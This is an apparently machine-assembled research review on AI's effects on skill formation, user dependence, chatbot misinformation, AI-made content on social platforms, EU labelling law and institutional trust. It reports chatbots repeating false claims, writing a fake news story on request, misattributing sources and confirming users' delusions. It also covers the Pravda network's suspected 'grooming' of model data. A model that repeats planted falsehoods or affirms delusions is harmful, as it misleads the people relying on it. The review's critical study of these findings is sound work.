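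Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without the chatbot. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did only about as well on the test as students who had practised without AI. The tutor prevented the harm but produced no extra learning. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that a school judging the two tools by practice scores would have considered both a great success.

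Ordinary school records can't replace this kind of experiment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they could not. But assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap does not measure AI's effect.

AI can also help people build lasting skills. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They practised with less effort, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors. Tsipursky also cites a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with AI.

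These results may differ because the AI took over different parts of the work. Someone can learn what a good letter looks like by reading one, but reading the answer to an equation gives little practice at solving it. An experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), fits this explanation. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but their skill was more closely related to how much reasoning they still did themselves than to how many times they asked.

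### Giving up after the AI is gone

People may also stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some could use GPT-5 in a sidebar, which already had the solution to each one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

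| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The evidence for worse performance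 is stronger than the evidence for giving up, which rests mainly on the first and third trials.

In the second trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the comparison group. This pattern resembles the difference between the chatbot and the tutor in the school experiment, but here people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the comparison group, so they were probably keener or more able to begin with. However, the groups' scores on the short first test did not differ significantly.

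The trials lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts or builds up. One of the three final fraction problems repeated a practice problem, which favoured people who had already worked it out themselves. No money was at stake, so participants lost nothing by skipping problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. If that is right, the effect could grow with daily use, but it could also disappear after an hour of ordinary work.

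### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

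The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
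| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who asked only about concepts finished almost as quickly as those who delegated everything, and they scored far higher. The groups in the table are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the results suggest which habits might help but don't show that they do.

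The pilot studies suggest that it has become hard to find people who will work without AI. In the first, 35% of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked the recordings. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user than a chat assistant, to reduce learning further. The experiment did not test these agents, which are now common.

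### How much of the work people hand over

Counting how often people accept advice works no better for a long programming job than for a conversation. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, instead estimate the share of the effort that a person passes to the AI. A program turns a recording of the person's screen and keystrokes into a list of n steps. A language model, GPT-5.2, then replaces each step that involved AI with the steps an average person would have needed to do it by hand, giving a longer list of m steps:

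offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a programmer finishes a job in 10 steps and uses AI in two of them, each of which would have taken five steps by hand. Without AI, the job would have taken 8 + 10 = 18 steps, so the score is 8/18, or 0.44.

The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance programmers who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four, because earlier work had found that people rely on tools more when short of time. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of their code that came from AI or in their ratings of their own mental effort.

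The score depends on a model's guess about work that nobody did, although human raters found more than 85% of a sample of the imagined steps plausible. It also counts every step as taking the same effort. Because it assumes an average person, an expert who saves a few minutes can get the same score as a beginner who could not have done the job.

A high offloading score does not necessarily mean that someone has learned less. After the job, the programmers answered ten questions about how their own code worked. Across all 40 programmers, the correlation between offloading and correct answers was only −0.145, which could easily be chance. It reached −0.44 when Padmakumar and colleagues left out a cluster of about 30% of the programmers, who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. Several of these programmers had used the AI for features they did not know how to build. The researchers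 picked out this cluster after seeing the results, so the stronger correlation needs confirming in new data.

### Signs of dependence in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They defined a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a person's values are seldom clear from a chat log, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe cases included those where Claude confirmed a delusion or a user handed over decisions in many parts of life.

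The most common kind of severe potential was for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Such regrets often surface after a conversation ends, so these two rates are probably too low.

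A model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations, which makes the small percentages uncertain. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This test is lenient, since a moderate rating counts as a match for a human's mild one. Mistakes especially affect the rates for rare categories. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would come to about 0.05%, most of the reported 0.076%. An earlier filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

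The researchers could not tell from the logs whether anyone had lost an ability, because they saw each conversation separately and did not know how the person had managed before. Some users said they could not get through the day or make a decision without Claude. About a quarter of the people who showed marked dependence seemed to have no other working source of support, which may be why they turned to an AI.

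In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on user ratings would be unlikely to notice the problem.

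### Whether losing a skill is a harm

People have always given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. In Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information scientist Kevin Crowston similarly suggests that people should think about which skills to keep and which to hand over. The same article reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, though this does not show whether they had lost any.

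The GPS argument works if the tool is nearly always available and does the job well. Suppose the fall in the Polish study was a real loss of skill, and doctors without AI now find adenomas in 22% of patients instead of 28%. Suppose also that they find them in 32% with AI. Patients as a whole are better off only if doctors use AI in more than 60% of colonoscopies. If AI adds nothing for experienced doctors, as in the Norwegian trial, no amount of use makes up for the loss.

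A lost skill matters more when people need it to catch the tool's errors, as in Bainbridge's argument about plant operators who must take over in an emergency. The programming experiment provides the most direct evidence on this, because Shen and Tamkin chose quiz questions to test the skills needed to supervise AI-written code, and AI use hurt debugging most. But the experiment measured what people failed to learn in one session, and the quiz did not ask them to review an AI's work. The colonoscopy studies are mainly about what happens when the tool is absent.

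Liu and colleagues argue that children need fractions to learn algebra, and they may also need persistence and many other skills for later learning. An adult who becomes slower at adding fractions has lost little, because a calculator can do it. The participants in the fraction trials were adults, so the school experiment is better evidence for the concern about children.

There is much less evidence on whether people get worse at checking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a study over several weeks by Rani and colleagues, found that people were more accurate with AI help. Over the weeks, their accuracy before receiving that help did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the items or people's motivation may explain the decline. A direct test would follow people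 with and without AI for months, then give both groups the same AI output with planted errors and count how many each group caught.

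## Counts of false content from AI assistants and on social platforms

The experiments on AI-written falsehoods measured what people do after they see one. Researchers have used two methods to study how often people see one in ordinary life. Some ask AI assistants questions and count the wrong answers. Others sample posts on social platforms and count how many are misleading and how many of those were made with AI's help. Both results depend heavily on which questions or posts the researchers start with.

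### Ordinary questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test AI assistants for its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences' searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not pick them for difficulty.

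Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster that were not in the broadcaster's reporting. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but only 20% had significant problems with accuracy. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), such as a link to a page that did not support the claim. Gemini accounts for much of the difference between the 45% and the 20%, because 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem. Overall, 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant problem, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. All four had significant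 accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

Many errors came from out-of-date information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. The error rate varied greatly by question. 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, so a different set of 30 questions could have produced a very different total.

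Two features of the study may have raised the total. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Few users would ask for this, and it gave the assistant an extra way to fail. The journalists were also judging how a possible competitor had treated their employer's work. The study did not compare the assistants' answers with search results or ordinary news articles, so it does not show whether people who use assistants are worse informed than they would otherwise be.

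The assistants seemed to be improving. In a similar test the BBC ran in December 2024, 51% of answers had a significant problem, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the new study. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Developers have since replaced the models used in both tests.

### Questions built on false claims

For each round of its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, chooses ten false claims that are spreading online and asks every chatbot it tests about each one in three ways. It asks whether the claim is true (a neutral prompt), asks for details as though the claim were true (a leading prompt), and asks for help spreading it, for instance by writing a news story (a malign prompt). Analysts record whether the chatbot corrects the claim, gives no useful answer or repeats it. They count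 an answer as repeating the claim even if it adds a word of caution.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The trend depends on which months are compared, since the rate fell from 40% in December 2024 (NewsGuard, *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 2025) to 20% in July 2025 (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025). The table adds the June 2025 round, which Talbot and Olson describe in detail in *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025).

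| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no useful answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Chatbots also corrected more false claims in August 2025 than a year earlier (65%, up from 51%). Both rates could rise because chatbots had gained web search and stopped declining to answer. Among the answers that took a position, the share repeating the falsehood rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller rise than in the headline figure. With only ten claims in a round, one or two that most chatbots repeat can also change the total substantially. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

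In June 2025, six of the 11 chatbots repeated the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during Iran's war with Israel, more than repeated any other false claim. The story had appeared in the *Telegraph* and on a large Australian news site, so a chatbot that preferred established outlets would still have got it wrong. Talbot and Olson checked the flight records and asked the tracking company, which a chatbot that only reads the web cannot do.

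#### How the prompt changes the rate

The wording of prompts strongly affected how often Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, repeated false claims. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, tested it with ten false claims about the 2026 Iran war. In English, Le Chat repeated one of the ten in response to neutral prompts, six in response to leading prompts and eight in response to malign ones. The overall rate of 50% is the average of the three rates.

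Real users probably don't ask the three kinds of question equally often. If 90% of their prompts about these claims were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malign, Le Chat would repeat the falsehood about 15% of the time. That rate would apply only to questions about known falsehoods, which are a small part of what people ask about the news.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts by noting that some users do arrive with assumptions or bad intentions. This is a good reason to test neutral, leading and malign prompts, but not to average the results, because the three types measure different harms. The answer to a neutral or leading prompt may mislead the person who sent it, while someone who sends a malign prompt already knows what they want, so the harm depends on whether other people read the result.

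#### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and asked six popular chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each, using no malign prompts. The chatbots corrected the story about three quarters of the time.

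The chatbots also left the story completely unchallenged less often than search engines did. This is a strong result for the chatbots because the test was lenient towards search. A page of results passed if it had even one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would have opened it. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to correct the story most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

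Some answers were hard to classify. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as corrections. The test was in English, and results may be worse in other languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, though it counted a refusal to answer as a failure.

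### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that, by NewsGuard's count, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. It suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by publishing falsehoods to get them into the models' training data or the search results chatbots use.

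Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They entered 13 prompts about Kremlin claims into four chatbots, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Most of the others called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third treated the site as one side of a disagreement.

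Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard, five matched obscure details in Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known claims that the press had widely debunked. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were responses to prompts in the first two groups. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompt. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

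Their evidence gives good reason to doubt that the 33% figure reflects ordinary use, but it is weaker on the cause. The 416 answers came from 13 prompts entered on one day, and Copilot produced almost all the citations. More importantly, a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would choose obscure subjects, where a false claim has little competition, so citations would cluster on those subjects under either explanation. An article in Lawfare treats some chatbot failures as side effects of widely spread stories and others as the result of deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

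An invented story also creates its own data void, because no reliable outlet has reported on something that did not happen. Le Chat confirmed a false story that the German chancellor had bought a "doomsday plane", citing a fake news site registered one day before it published the story. To test whether chatbots get false claims from web search or from training, researchers could ask the same questions with search switched off. Chatbots that still repeated the claims would have absorbed them in training.

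NPR describes work by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The work also found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve the tools' answers. Publishing accurate information on neglected subjects should therefore help, whether propagandists targeted those subjects or just happened to write about them.

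### What a share of misinformation is a share of

Studies of content on social platforms use different denominators, so the same amount of AI material can look large or small.

Figures based on flagged posts cover only what users noticed and reported. Figures based on fact-checked items depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine, which tends to be content that is already popular and can be checked. Neither measures how much of an ordinary person's feed is misleading. A random sample of all posts would come closer, but most posts have few viewers. Suppose a platform has 100 false videos, of which 99 have 1,000 views each and one has 901,000. The popular video is 1% of the false videos but about 90% of their views. Weighting the sample by views makes each post's chance of selection proportional to its audience, so the sample approximates what people saw.

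### A view-weighted sample from four countries

The SIMODS project, led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, studied six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* covers posts from October 2025. The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts by searching for keywords on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, then drew a view-weighted sample of 500 posts for each platform in each country. Professional fact-checkers classified each post and noted whether misleading ones contained AI-generated images or video.

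The last column of the table multiplies the other two to estimate how much of the sampled exposure was both misleading and partly AI-made.

| Platform | Misleading posts, share of sampled exposure | AI-generated material, share of misleading posts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
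| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying the two rates gives only rough estimates, because the rates may be weighted differently. The 6% figure for AI-made misinformation on TikTok covers only five subjects prone to false claims and leaves out posts that fact-checkers judged irrelevant, so it is not a share of everything people watch there. If those subjects made up a tenth of what people watched, AI-made misinformation on them would be about 0.6% of all viewing, and any on other subjects would add to that.

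The choice of keywords probably raised the rates further. Half of them were neutral, such as "migrants", while the rest were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The fact-checkers dropped any keyword in this second group that did not lead to popular misinformation in the first 20 results. The comparison between platforms is more reliable than the rates themselves, since the researchers used the same keywords on every platform.

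The AI share has errors in both directions. Fact-checkers identified AI material by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text, so they must have missed some. But a post counted if it contained any AI-generated image or video, even if the false claim was in a caption written by a person. In such cases, AI made the post easier to produce or more attractive but did not create the falsehood.

Health was the main subject of the AI items, accounting for 57% of them on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. One YouTube channel featured "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat with fake diplomas on the wall. In a video with 61,700 views, she claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans, but there is no solid evidence for this. The channel had 27,800 subscribers and earned money from YouTube. Public discussion of AI misinformation is mostly about political deepfakes rather than health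 content like this.

This was the first time the project had measured the AI figures, so a later round is needed to show whether the share is rising. Science Feedback nevertheless describes the figures as a sign of rapid growth.

### Flagged posts on X

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied posts on X that were flagged through Community Notes, a system in which users attach corrections to each other's posts. A note becomes public only if users who usually disagree rate it as helpful. The current version of the paper covers 82,076 posts that received a public note between January 2023 and January 2025. The researchers used a language model to analyze the notes and identified 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as containing AI-generated content.

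AI posts received 40% more views on average than other flagged posts, and about 10% of all views of flagged posts. After Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for subject, media type and account size, AI posts still had 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes. They came from accounts with fewer followers on average. They were more often about entertainment (19%, against 10% of other flagged posts) and less often about politics (39%, against 47%).

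The study also used a language model to rate how believable the posts were. It rated 77% of the AI posts as low in believability, compared with 62% of the others, and people who compared a sample of the posts largely agreed with it. The model had been told that every post was misleading, which may have lowered all the scores.

Flagging alone could produce some of these patterns. Users are more likely to notice an absurd AI picture than a convincing one, so believable fakes may be missing from the data. They may also correct an AI joke only once it has become popular, which would make AI posts look more viral than they are. The 7.3% is not directly comparable with the 4.4% that SIMODS found on X, because the dates, countries and ways of selecting posts differ.

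### Elections and war

Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections, which were held in countries with about half the world's population. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk for the next two years, partly because of AI.

The counts afterwards were low. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation on elections, politics and social issues that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and the figure covers only what fact-checkers examined and recognised as AI. In an independent review, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Some campaigns, for example, used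 AI to translate a candidate's speech. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

Even a low share can include a few items that matter, so these findings do not show that AI was harmless. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that an AI-generated video of a military coup in France convinced an African leader, who sent it to President Macron in December 2025. The findings also do not describe current tools, because video generators have improved greatly since 2024. The SIMODS shares for TikTok and YouTube are many times higher than Meta's 1%, though the denominators and platforms differ.

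Evidence from the 2026 Iran war is more about what assistants said than what circulated. The false claims in the Le Chat test show that people often don't need AI to create wartime falsehoods. Iranian state media took credit for shooting down an American F-15 when Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three by mistake, and they described a strike on a civilian satellite station as an attack on an Israeli military centre. Both stories misdescribed real events. But AI can help to spread such claims, and Le Chat wrote a convincing news report of the F-15 story on request.

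The counts from SIMODS and X also predate the US midterm elections of November 2026, so they cannot show whether AI content was more common then than in 2024.

### Whether demand limits misinformation

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The internet already held far more false content than anyone could read, yet most people saw little of it because they got their news from mainstream sources. The minority who consumed a lot of misinformation sought it out and could already find plenty, so producing more would change little.

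*Generative propaganda* found that DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, increased its output after adopting AI, while its articles remained about as persuasive to readers in a survey experiment. This is evidence that AI increases the supply of propaganda, but the study compared one site before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the increase. The study also measured output, and a site can publish more articles without gaining readers, so the finding does not refute the argument of Simon and colleagues.

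The newer counts from video platforms are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI only replaces older kinds of misinformation. TikTok mostly shows people videos its algorithm has chosen, so they can see misinformation they never looked for. Replacement alone would leave the rate of misinformation unchanged, but on TikTok it rose from about 20% in spring 2025 to 25% in October. Removing every AI item from the October sample would bring the rate back to about 20%. This is suggestive at most, because the spring sample must also have included AI items that nobody counted.

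Demand still matters on these platforms, because videos that people skip don't spread. Many viewers want simple health advice, and videos with an invented doctor can supply it at almost no cost. Science Feedback found that 81% of eligible YouTube channels that repeatedly posted misinformation appeared to earn advertising revenue, compared with 90% for credible channels. Because videos like these cost little to make and can earn money per view, they can multiply to meet demand that human producers had not found worth serving.

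The argument also fits AI assistants poorly. Someone who asks a chatbot a neutral question wants the truth and is not looking for any falsehood they receive. The Pravda network's millions of articles would be a waste of effort if they reached only people who visited the site, but a chatbot may repeat one to someone who never would have. The low rates that Alyukov and colleagues found suggest that this seldom happens on well-covered subjects.

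### Labels and the law

Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation in the SIMODS sample carried a visible label. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These are probably shares of all the AI items, since they add up to almost exactly the total. They cannot be the rates within each platform, because the overall rate would then be at most 14%. If they are shares of all the AI items, most of the labelled ones were on TikTok.

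Platforms also differ in where they put a label. TikTok shows it on the video, YouTube puts it in the description, and Facebook and Instagram put it in a menu that users have to open. X and LinkedIn have no specific rule requiring one.

EU law now requires some labelling, mostly by the companies that supply AI tools and the people who make content with them. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers of AI generators must mark their output so that software can detect it. People who use the tools professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties took effect in August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus gave providers of existing systems a few more months to add the marks.

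Article 50 does not require platforms to label what their users upload. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to public debate, and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do it. Science Feedback found no rule that explicitly required platforms to label AI content systematically. Its October 2025 figures predate the new duties, so they are a baseline for judging the law and do not show that it has failed.

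The duties may also miss much of the content that SIMODS found. They exempt people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appears authentic. It is unclear whether this definition covers a doctor who never existed. The marks that providers add could close this gap if they survive editing and uploading and if platforms choose to read them.

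## Surveys of trust in institutions and in AI

If AI were doing large-scale damage to trust in newspapers, courts or governments, the damage might show up in opinion polls. Pollsters have asked some of the same questions for decades, so researchers can compare answers from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Polls may measure trust in an institution, trust in AI, or worry about what AI will do to institutions. Someone can worry about AI-made fakes and still trust their newspaper, as readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* did after taking its picture quiz, so more worry about AI is not evidence of less trust in institutions.

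### How wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who trust the news depends heavily on the question asked. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 US adults, 17% had confidence in newspapers. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that 33% trusted the mass media in a September Gallup poll. The figures were much higher in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,193 adults the same month, reported in *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen in the Past Year* (2026).

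| What the question was about | Answers counted as trust | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence | 17% |
| The mass media, reporting fully, accurately and fairly | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust | 33% |
| Information from national news organisations | "A lot of" or "some" trust | 62% |
| Information from local news organisations | "A lot of" or "some" trust | 75% |

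Much of the gap arises because Pew counts the answer "some" as trust and Gallup does not. Another 35% of people in the June poll had "some" confidence in newspapers, and counting them would raise the total from 17% to 52%. The subject may matter too, since people asked about "the mass media" could think of outlets they dislike, while those asked about "local news" could think of one they use.

Changes in the answers to the same question over time are more informative than the result of any single poll. But the June poll has a margin of error of four points, so the results of two polls of that size must differ by about six points before the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

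### Trust before and after ChatGPT

Most of the long decline in Americans' trust in institutions happened before ChatGPT was released. The table combines figures from Gallup and Pew with the trust-in-government series from Bell (2025), *Public Trust in Government*.

| Trust or confidence in | Earlier reading | Last reading before ChatGPT | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 77% (1964) | 20% (May 2022) | 17% (September 2025) |
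| Information from national news organisations | 76% (2016) | 61% (August 2022) | 62% (September 2026) |
| Newspapers | 33% (1998) | 16% (June 2022) | 17% (June 2026) |
| Television news | 34% (1998) | 11% (June 2022) | 14% (June 2026) |
| Supreme Court | 50% (1998) | 25% (June 2022) | 27% (June 2026) |
| Criminal justice system | 24% (1998) | 14% (June 2022) | 17% (June 2026) |
| Medical system | 40% (1998) | 38% (June 2022) | 28% (June 2026) |

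Trust in the federal government began to fall during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, and it has not risen above 30% since 2007. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* reports that trust in the mass media was between 68% and 72% in the 1970s and had dropped to 53% by 1997. Trust in the media first fell to 32% in 2016, according to Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*. It was 40% in 2020, 28% in 2025 and 33% in 2026.

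Gallup asked about confidence in 16 institutions in both June 2022 and June 2026. Confidence rose for nine, fell for six and stayed the same for one, and the average change was close to zero. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that average confidence has been below 30% for five years in a row, starting with the 2022 poll, which Gallup carried out five months before ChatGPT appeared.

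The medical system is the main exception, with confidence falling ten points since 2022. The timing fits a harm from AI, but confidence had already dropped from 51% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, to 38% in 2022. Whatever caused the earlier decline could also have caused the later one.

Trust in news rose in 2026, although more people were using AI. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the rise in Gallup's figure mainly to Republicans, whose trust rose from 8% to 22% while Democrats' fell from 51% to 50%. Pew found gains in both parties, from 44% to 50% among Republicans and from 69% to 73% among Democrats.

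Politics can move trust much further than this. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, Democrats' trust in the federal government fell from 35% to 9% and Republicans' rose from 11% to 26%. A May 2026 poll of registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), which used different wording, also found more trust among Republicans (33%) than Democrats (18%). Shifts this large could easily hide a small effect of AI.

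International surveys show modest changes in trust. In late 2023, the *Survey on Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covered 30 of its members. It found that 39% of people trusted their national government, rating it at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 44% had low or no trust. In the countries also surveyed in 2021, trust had fallen by about two percentage points. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, which covers dozens of countries, found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time in 2023, 2024 and 2025, down from 44% in 2021, during the pandemic.

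### What people think of AI

Polls find that Americans are mostly wary of AI. International surveys tend to find that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous.

These general attitudes don't show whether people believe a chatbot's answers, or whether AI has changed their view of a court or newspaper. Someone can be wary of AI and still follow its advice. In the investment game described earlier, a stated preference for human advisers had no overall effect on behaviour.

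In Gallup's June polls, confidence in large technology companies, which include some AI developers, fell from 32% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 20% in 2026. Gallup asks about technology companies in general, so the answers may reflect views of social media or online shopping as much as of AI.

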